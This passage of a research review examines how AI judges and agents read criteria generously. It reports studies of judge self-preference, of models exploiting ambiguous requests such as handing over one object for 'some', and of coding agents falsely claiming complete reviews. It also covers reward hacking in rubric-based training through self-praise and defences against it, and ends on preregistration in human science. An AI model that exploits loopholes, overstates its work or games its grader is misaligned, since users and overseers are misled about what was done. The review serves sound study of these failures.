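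Some of the bias may come from consistent taste. A model that ranks answers higher for citing clinical guidelines will tend to cite them in its own answers. It could then favour its own work even while interpreting the grading criteria the same way for every answer. A judge may also sometimes be right about its own answer when the others are wrong. The study can't rule this out, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers.

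### Names and labels

Hiding which model wrote each answer didn't reduce the bias. On 200 of the medical questions, Ansari and colleagues also showed the judges the models' names. The bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible.

Telling a judge that the work is its own has a different effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which writing style could not reveal the author. Ten models repeatedly picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored their own and one another's selections for qualities such as originality and coherence.

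Without labels, most judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. They also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing answers.

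The researchers then labeled the selections by author, sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the label was "your own selection" than when it was "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and the real author had no effect on scores. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

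This is the best evidence here that a judge's belief about who wrote something can change its verdict on identical work, but it doesn't show how. The judge might apply a looser meaning of "original" to work labeled as its own, or it might keep the same meaning and add a few tenths of a point.

The two studies are compatible if judges don't reliably recognize their own model's name as referring to them. The label experiment is probably more relevant to self-evaluation. A model that has just finished a task has the whole history of its work in its context, so removing a name wouldn't disguise the author.

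### Choosing a reading to suit a goal

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested more directly whether models choose an interpretation because of its result. In three types of scenario, models received a goal and an ambiguous request that conflicted with it.

In one experiment, the model has a supply of objects and must comply with the user, but its goal is to keep as many objects as possible. The user asks for "some". Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials (66%), often even when it had 10,000. When the researchers asked what the user wanted, it always answered more than one, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models generally gave more than one.

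Another type of scenario used rules that combine "and" with "or". In one card game, a card earns 10 points if it "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The player has a black, heart-shaped card with an H. There are two ways to group the conditions:

- (diamond and white) or H: the card meets the condition and earns 10 points.
- diamond and (white or H): the card doesn't meet the condition and earns 90.

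Claude 3.7 Sonnet set out both readings and argued for the one with the payoff of 90. A single choice like this could be a coincidence, so Choi and colleagues paired each problem with a version that reversed the two payoffs. A model that always groups the conditions in the same way gets the better payoff in one version and the worse payoff in the other, averaging 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model can average more than 50 only by changing its reading to suit the payoff.

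Larger models tended to score above 50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, though still far from 100. When the rule had only one possible result, Claude gave the correct answer 93% of the time, so it wasn't claiming the higher payoff every time. A similar test with tax rules is harder to interpret, because many models predicted that the government would prefer people to pay less tax.

The last type of scenario came from research on people and consisted of 36 short stories with multiple-choice answers. In one, a boss asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the worker can fill it, add a single sheet or refuse. The models that exploited the word "some" in the first experiment also tended to choose loopholes here. It made no consistent difference whether the request came from a boss, a colleague or a subordinate.

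All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, but a newer one, Claude Opus 4.7, behaved similarly in the immigration experiment. When the instructions favoured one conclusion, it changed its verdicts far more than its estimates. In both experiments, however, the prompt supplied the goal. Neither experiment tests whether a model grading its own answer would favour that answer without being told to.

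### "Done" and what the agent did

Many misleading reports from coding agents contain false statements about what the agent did, so they don't depend on the word "done" being open to wide interpretation.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent has to review a large collection of files. They tested 12 models in 1,140 runs and checked each final report against the record of which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, which is a lenient standard.

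Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. The final reports for those 774 incomplete reviews divide as follows:

| How the report treated the gap | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

A fair-minded person might accept that an agent has "reviewed" a file it skimmed, but not one it never opened, so the 52.8% are false statements. Generous readings are more likely among the runs that Smyth and colleagues counted as complete. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent had read fewer than half the lines, so a claim to have reviewed everything would be true only in a weak sense.

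Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary tasks, because Smyth and colleagues designed demanding reviews after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. Claude Opus 4.8 classified the reports, so a preference for its own model family could bias comparisons between Claude and other models. It had a list of the unopened files, which should limit this bias.

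Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports from real programming sessions and found that 162 of 435 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. They also classified 339 claims from cases where a user had challenged the agent and it had admitted or corrected the problem. Of these, 69.3% overstated how far the work had succeeded, while 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken.

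The category of overstated success would usually include cases where a model reads "done" generously, but it would also include many claims that are false on any reasonable reading. Some examples from the study show the difference.

| Claim | What the records show | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "7 locations updated" | One of the seven did not receive the change | False statement |
| "Done", for changes to a pull request | The tests passed, but the agent pushed the changes to a different branch | The work never reached the place the user had asked for |
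| A plugin "should start normally" | It passed a test with a stand-in for the real service | Claim goes beyond the evidence |
| A list has "infinite scroll" | The list loads more items only when the user presses a button | Loose use of a term |

Replacing the doubtful word with a description of what happened is a useful check. "I finished the changes and pushed them to a different branch" would be true, but a user waiting for the pull request wouldn't call that done. The agent's claim therefore isn't an acceptable use of the word, even though the agent did all the work it describes. "Infinite scroll" is closer to acceptable, since some users wouldn't mind pressing a button.

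Neither study shows that agents are more generous to themselves than to others, because neither tests how they report on the same work when a different agent did it. Agents may describe unfinished work as finished no matter who did it.

Another model can also miss loose claims. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it missed the one about infinite scroll. A detector they built with the same model, using explicit checks for scope and evidence, caught it. Across all the reports in the comparison, the detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the simple request. The detector also raised fewer false alarms, though it sometimes required more proof than the human annotators did.

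## What happens when training rewards a generous reading?

A generous verdict inflates one score in an evaluation, but in training it also makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that earned the verdict. Researchers have measured this effect in rubric-based reinforcement learning, a common way to train models on tasks without a checkable answer, such as giving medical advice.

### From verdict to update

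One training step works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A judge model decides whether each answer meets each criterion in the prompt's rubric.
3. The rubric score of answer $i$, the weighted share of criteria it meets, becomes its reward $R_i$.
4. The training program compares the answers with one another. Each answer's advantage is $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, taken over the group.
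5. An update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of a verdict that can distort this process. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives, but the judge passes an answer that only notes that guidelines differ between regions.

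Suppose this criterion has a weight of 4, and two others, giving a check-up interval and telling the patient to contact the clinic, each have a weight of 3. The table shows four possible answers and what happens if the judge wrongly passes answer B on location.

| Answer | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward with the generous verdict | Advantage with the generous verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
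| A: asks for the location, gives an interval | 0.7 | +1.26 | 0.7 | +0.76 |
| B: notes regional differences, mentions the clinic | 0.3 | −0.98 | 0.7 | +0.76 |
| C: gives an interval, mentions the clinic | 0.6 | +0.70 | 0.6 | +0.15 |
| D: mentions the clinic | 0.3 | −0.98 | 0.3 | −1.68 |

One generous verdict moves B from joint last to joint first, so the update now makes answers like B more likely. Asking the question no longer gives answer A an advantage over B.

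This can happen even if the model being trained never chooses a reading. In many set-ups only the judge receives the rubric, so the model may not even see the criterion. The judge interprets the wording, and the update reinforces whichever answers benefited from that reading. If the judge were equally generous to all four answers, the location criterion would add the same amount to every reward and would not change how the answers rank.

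### New credits that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, using either a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics and instructions, but its verdicts did not affect training.

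Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel judges rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Here $N$ is 1 if the training judge passes a criterion that it failed at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

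| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger models were no less prone to this. With the weak judge and medical questions, the rate for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

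The rate can rise even if the model isn't getting better at fooling the judge. If false credits stayed at 39 per checkpoint while genuine ones fell from 61 to 21, the rate would rise from 39% to 65% because real improvement was running out. Improvement did run out in the medical run with the weak judge, where the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

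HealthBench, the medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gives a separate check on quality. Training with the weak judge raised the model's score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but the score then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it ended at 0.316. So the weak judge's errors erased some of the gain, but the model still scored higher than before training.

The panel's verdicts also only approximate the intended reading. On a separate set of medical answers graded by experts, the panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' fails with a macro-F1 of 80.5 out of 100, a score that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2, so the panel is not clearly right when the two disagree. Each configuration also had only one training run.

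### Generous readings and plain mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. One criterion from their data can illustrate all three. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinning of the blood).

| Error | Share of cases | An answer that should fail this criterion |
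|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion accepted as the whole | 36.0% | Says that plasma increases more than red cells, but not that this thins the blood |
| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | Says that the blood becomes thinner, leaving the reader to infer the change in plasma |
| A related idea accepted as the required one | 29.4% | Says that total blood volume increases |

Accepting part of a compound criterion is a plain mistake because the grading instructions say that an answer must meet every part, except where a list follows words such as "for example". The second group also includes many plain mistakes. In nearly half of its cases (16.6% of all cases), the answer made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion required.

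The other cases depend more on the criterion's wording. If the criterion is "conveys that the blood becomes thinner", a fair-minded reader could accept an answer that only implies it, but "states that" leaves little room for implication. A related idea may be close enough when two terms overlap in ordinary use. Staying on topic is enough for "discusses treatment options" but not for a criterion that requires a specific claim. Criteria that require specific claims carry about half of the rubric weight in the data.

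At least half of the errors are therefore plain mistakes. The true share is probably much higher, because the exploitation rate counts only criteria that all three panel judges reject. At least one of the three will often accept a reading that is generous but acceptable, which excludes the case from the count, so the rate is better evidence about judges' mistakes than about interpretive latitude.

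Fan and Yoon confirmed in a direct test that judges give credit for missing content. They took 1,000 answers that had passed a criterion in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the criteria it had passed before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When they deleted generic statements instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their passes, so removing the required content made a surprisingly small difference.

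### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when comparing the answers without it.

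On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness. But they rated it 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. Its answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, disclaimer or format, and only 9% penalises errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. The evidence is correlational, though, and the researchers did not test a rubric with more penalties.

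The judge can be right about every criterion and still produce this result, so a generous reading of the criteria isn't needed to explain it. The room for interpretation is in the word "better", and the judges without the rubric also had a prompt that favoured one interpretation. It told them to score conciseness and relevance, to pay special attention to factual errors, and to rank a short accurate answer above a long list with several errors. A user who wanted every possible cause of a symptom might prefer the longer answer, but would be unlikely to prefer one with more false claims.

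The disagreement was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where judges without the rubric preferred the original model in about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. HealthBench's own rubrics give more weight to penalties, at 22.5%.

### Influencing the grader

A model can also raise its reward by writing things that influence the judge but don't help the user. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the paper on adding criteria during training, cites earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers in sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant". The judge often took the sentence as evidence that the advice was relevant.

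To study such effects under control, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL. One judge grades the answer against the rubric, and a second judge checks for a feature that has nothing to do with the task. The reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

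where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present. Because the two parts are separate, the researchers can see when the model starts to earn the bonus at the expense of the task.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a bonus for self-praise. The total reward rose, but the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1. Training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Bonuses for certain words or for phrases of blessing did less harm, leaving scores of 44.4 and 43.2.

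The researchers date the start of reward hacking to step 68 for the blessings, step 91 for the favoured words and step 460 for self-praise. In the first 60 steps, self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, so training for quality at first discouraged it. A short test run could therefore have missed self-praise, the most damaging of the three.

No hacking appeared in two of the eight combinations of bonus and data set, perhaps because the model rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance. CHERRL shows what a model can learn from a known bias of a chosen size, but not how large such biases are in ordinary judges.

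### Models trained on their own verdicts

When a model supplies its own reward, errors in its grading can reinforce errors in its writing. This can happen without self-preference, though self-preference could make it worse.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without a reference solution, and train on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

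If a share $a$ of answers is correct, and the judge passes a share $f$ of wrong answers and fails a share $m$ of correct ones, then

$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a.$$

A model that is right 20% of the time can overstate its success by up to 80 points, and one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10. In line with this, the model overstated its success by only 9 points when it could reason before answering, and not at all on TruthfulQA, where it was already 89% accurate. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the model's verdicts, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

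Using other judges didn't solve the problem. Even a rule that required judges from three model families to agree passed 65% of the wrong answers after training, averaged over three runs. But when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in only three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

Having the judge write its own solution before using the model's answer helped far more than adding judges. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution while looking at the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write its solution first. In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and Zhou rewarded the model when the two answers matched. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy didn't improve.

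These errors were on problems with one correct number, so they were plain mistakes, not generous readings. The remedy also needs a judge that can solve the problem. An open-ended task has no single answer to write down first, and Zhou leaves open what a judge should commit to instead.

Several other studies report good results from self-assigned rewards:

- *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) has a model grade its answers against rubrics. In preliminary experiments its ability to grade did not decline during training, and doing without a separate judge cut the time per step by up to 30%.
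- In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned nearly as much from its own judgments as from those of much larger judges, on four sets of open-ended questions.
- *StraTA* (2026) trains agents that flag their own bad steps. Their agreement with GPT-5.5 about which steps were bad rose from 72.6% to 90.1% in the first 50 training steps.

These findings don't contradict Zhou's, because something else constrained the model. In the first study, a rubric broke the judgment into specific criteria, and in *StraTA* the self-assigned reward had a small weight alongside a reward for completing the task. *Grad2Reward* is weaker evidence on reward hacking because it compares judges with one another, and a small judge and a large one could both be too generous.

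### Rubrics revised during training

If a model has learned to exploit a loose criterion, the obvious remedy is to tighten it. But someone who revises a rubric after seeing answers is also deciding late what counts as success. Three methods handle this problem quite differently.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* adds criteria at every training step. A separate model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version, and turns the differences into about eight new weighted criteria. It is instructed to draw every new criterion from one of the answers, not from its own knowledge. As a result, the method can catch problems nobody anticipated, such as self-praise. It improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

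The new criteria immediately help grade the answers that inspired them, so the standard is set after the answers are written. Two features limit the damage. The same expanded rubric applies to every answer to a prompt, so no answer gets its own standard, and the researchers measured progress with fixed rubrics that left out the new criteria.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model both to answer questions and to write the rubrics. It starts from the problem that rubrics often stop distinguishing between answers. In one run that alternated between the two jobs on a fixed schedule, the share of prompts on which every answer got the same reward rose from 32% at step 200 to 44% at step 1,000. On those prompts, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

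When varied answers get nearly equal scores, their method stores the highest and lowest scorers and trains the model to write a rubric that separates them. If $m_{\text{old}}$ is the old rubric's lead for the higher scorer and $m_{\text{new}}$ is the lead under the new rubric, the reward for writing the new rubric is

$$\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)}, \quad \text{limited to between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

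Suppose the old rubric gave two answers 0.52 and 0.50. Any new rubric that widens the lead to 0.05 earns the full reward, and one that reverses the order earns a negative reward, even if the second answer is better. If the scores were equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer the new rubric should favour. This step uses no outside label, so the model can earn reward by finding a reason for a preference that began as noise.

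The method beat the strongest fixed schedule on all eight test tasks, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A frozen judge has to apply each new rubric, and this may rule out far-fetched criteria. But the reward for a rubric measures how clearly it separates two answers, not whether it ranks the better one higher.

Fan and Yoon put the most restrictions on revision. They warn that revising a rubric from a model's answers "risks drifting toward what the policy already does", where "policy" means the model in training. Their method therefore fixes the meaning of the initial rubric and allows changes only to its wording. For example, it could replace "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". A revision must improve agreement with a reference panel on a separate set of answers, and a reviewing model must confirm that the requirement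 is the same. The revised rubric applies only to the next stage of training, so it is in place before the model writes the answers it grades.

By the end, the method had revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria. Compared with ordinary training on a fixed rubric, the full method raised accuracy by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a test with definite answers, and raised scores on the hard part of HealthBench by about 3 points. Its lead over the best alternative training algorithm was only 0.2 to 1.8 points on PubMedQA, with one run per configuration.

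Fan and Yoon suggest that rubric revisions help by matching the errors the model is making at the time. A fresh Qwen3-4B trained on the final rubric alone scored 9.0 on HealthBench's hard questions, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model, 10.6 for ordinary training on the initial rubric, and 13.0 for the full method. The gains may not come from better capturing what the rubric's author wanted, since that should have helped the fresh model too. If Fan and Yoon are right, the revisions would be useful for teaching but doubtful as a final standard for grading.

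### Dropping criteria at random

A simpler defence keeps the rubric's wording but varies which criteria count towards the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as overfitting to a single brittle rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) address this by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria.

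The method makes the reward less reliable for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both answers have an expected lead of 3 points. But the standard deviation is 3 points for the first answer's lead and only 1.2 for the second's, so training reinforces the broad improvement more steadily. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

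Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to questions from other data sets. The table shows the scores Claude gave.

| Test set | Fixed rubric, peak | Fixed rubric, steps 400–600 | Half the criteria dropped, peak | Half the criteria dropped, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

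Dropout gains 2 and 7 points late in training, but it only slows the decline. On ResearchQA, the score still falls 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 for the fixed rubric. Stopping the fixed-rubric run at its peak would have given a much better model than continuing with dropout.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training judge's scores keep rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They generate answers with the rubric in the model's prompt, then compare the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

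Dropout also doesn't change how the judge interprets the criteria. If the judge accepts any bulleted list as "well organised", the list still earns credit whenever that criterion is in use, and may earn credit under a similar criterion when it is dropped. Dropping similar criteria together improved results further in both subjects and at all three model sizes. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, scoring 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard late in training.

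### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes in a rubric before training begins. In their method, RubricArmor, one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another confirms the defect. A third revises the rubric so that the bad answer fails, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

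In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, and the repaired one fills the omission by also checking the location. In another example, the rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't give the correct one, so a wrong definition passes. The repaired rubric states the correct definition, which removes interpretive latitude rather than filling an omission.

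The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

They then trained three models with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by small margins. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate was 33.6% with RubricArmor, 32.4% with the next best method, and 28.9% without this training.

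The evidence that this reduces reward hacking is indirect. The gains remained after adjusting for length and style, which suggests that the models weren't just writing longer answers, but the researchers didn't measure how often the judge gave undeserved credit during training. Repair also relies on a model to decide which defects are serious. If that model misunderstands what the user wanted, it will write the mistake into the rubric, and the judge will grade every later answer against the wrong standard.

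## What has preregistration achieved among human researchers?

Preregistration is the main remedy human researchers have tried against forking paths. Before seeing any results, they put a dated plan on a public register, which keeps the original even if they later change their minds. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, describe two practices that this should reduce. One is p-hacking, or selecting data or analyses because they give a significant result. The other is HARKing ("hypothesising after results known"), which is the closer parallel to a late reading because the researcher changes what the study was supposed to show.

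A detailed plan for a trial of a blood-pressure drug would name the primary outcome (the measure used to judge whether the drug worked), such as systolic pressure after 12 weeks. It would also give the number of patients, the reasons for excluding anyone, the statistical model and the threshold for success.

Registries often require much less than a full pre-analysis plan, which covers matters such as data cleaning and the exact regressions. Economists who use the American Economic Association's registry have to list their main outcomes, but attaching a plan is optional, and about half do so. In psychology, preregistration normally means that there is such a plan.

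A registered report adds peer review by a journal, whose reviewers assess the introduction and methods before the researchers collect any data. If the editor accepts this plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, and reviewers later check that the researchers followed the plan. *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Researchers can add unplanned analyses at the end, but changes to the plan must be minor and need the editor's approval.

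### Positive results in registered reports

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

A short calculation shows how implausible 96% is. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the hypotheses are true, that each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (a common target), and that 5% of tests on false hypotheses come out positive anyway. Then

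$$\text{positive share} = 0.8\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi),$$

which can't exceed 80% even if every hypothesis is true. A share of 44% would mean that about half the hypotheses are true, which is believable. Many failures must therefore be missing from the ordinary papers, or appear there as successes.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from choices made after seeing the data. A journal that commits in advance to publishing a study can't reject it for finding nothing, and researchers have less reason to leave a disappointing study unpublished. Researchers may also choose the format more often for hypotheses they doubt. Some use it to repeat earlier studies, but this explains little of the gap. Excluding direct replications, the share of positive results in registered reports was still only 50%, according to the preprint of *An excess of positive results*.

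Preregistration without journal review has a weaker record. Pick and colleagues found only one study that examined it separately from registered reports. In that study, the split between positive and null results differed by one percentage point between preregistered papers and others. The average effect size was 0.29 in preregistered papers and 0.36 in the others. The study found no evidence that preregistration had reduced p-hacking or HARKing.

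### Heart trials before and after registration

Self-selection is less of a concern when registration is compulsory. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered before publication, while all 25 later ones were. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57%) but only 2 of the later ones (8%).

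Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to pick the outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the two that succeeded on the primary outcome are among the 12. That rate is almost the same as the rate before 2000, and six or seven times the rate on the declared outcome. The gap between picking an outcome afterwards and declaring it in advance is a close human counterpart to the gap between any-reading and intended-reading success. The match isn't exact, because a fair-minded doctor might not accept all of those other measures as signs that the treatment worked.

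Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care improved over the same period, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. The outcomes measured also changed. By a rough sorting of their list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an intermediate sign such as blood pressure, weight or artery narrowing as the primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This change can't explain the whole drop, because among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

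Many of the later trials were also registered after they had started. Twelve of the 25 first received funding before 1997, when the law creating the registry was passed. Their researchers may have fixed the primary outcome in an internal protocol, but the public entry probably came later. Kaplan and Irvin therefore tested registration before publication, which is a weaker safeguard than registration before anyone sees data.

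### What a full plan adds

Economists can register a study without writing a detailed plan, so *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) could examine registration and plans separately. It uses 15,992 test statistics from 314 papers on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021.

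They looked for a surplus of results that only just pass the 5% significance threshold, a sign that researchers chose analyses to pass it. They also estimated how many times more likely significant results were to be published than non-significant ones.

| Papers | Number | Relative chance of publication for a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 83 | 1.65 |
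| Preregistered, no full plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Preregistered, full plan | 44 | 1.38 |

Registration alone made almost no difference on either measure. Among preregistered papers, however, those with a full plan showed less bias. The share of results close to the 5% threshold that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in papers with a plan. This difference did not appear at the more lenient 10% threshold.

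When Brodeur and colleagues compared papers with a full plan to *unregistered* trials, the advantage at the 5% threshold was no longer significant. The 10-point gap may therefore partly reflect unusually poor results among researchers who registered without a plan, which makes it weaker evidence for full plans. Some of these researchers may have wanted the credential of registration without being bound by a plan, a possibility that Brodeur and colleagues leave for future research.

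The economists also chose whether to write plans, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might not hold if journals required plans. Their preregistered plan didn't cover this part of the analysis, which they label exploratory.

### Vague entries and switched outcomes

A preregistered plan can leave interpretive latitude. Brodeur and colleagues found entries that listed outcomes such as "female empowerment" or "business practices". They contrast "health outcomes" with the more specific "incidence of cardiac arrest". An author who registers "health outcomes" can report whichever measure of health improved and still match the entry. About a third of the estimates in preregistered papers concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention.

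Medical researchers often depart from specific entries too. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. If the authors declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, so the audit measured undisclosed switching.

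Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The trial authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying so.

The 87% figure includes trials whose only fault was a missing or extra secondary outcome, which may not have affected the main conclusion. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome altogether, which is much more serious. COMPare didn't test whether the changes made results look better, but Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of eight studies on this question, in which switching favoured significant results in about half the trials.

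### A retracted paper about rigour

One prominent study of preregistration also had this defect. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2024), in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, reported that 86% of their attempts to replicate new findings succeeded. When one laboratory repeated another's study, the effect was on average 97% as large as the original. They credited these results to practices including large samples and preregistration, and stated that they had preregistered all their analyses.

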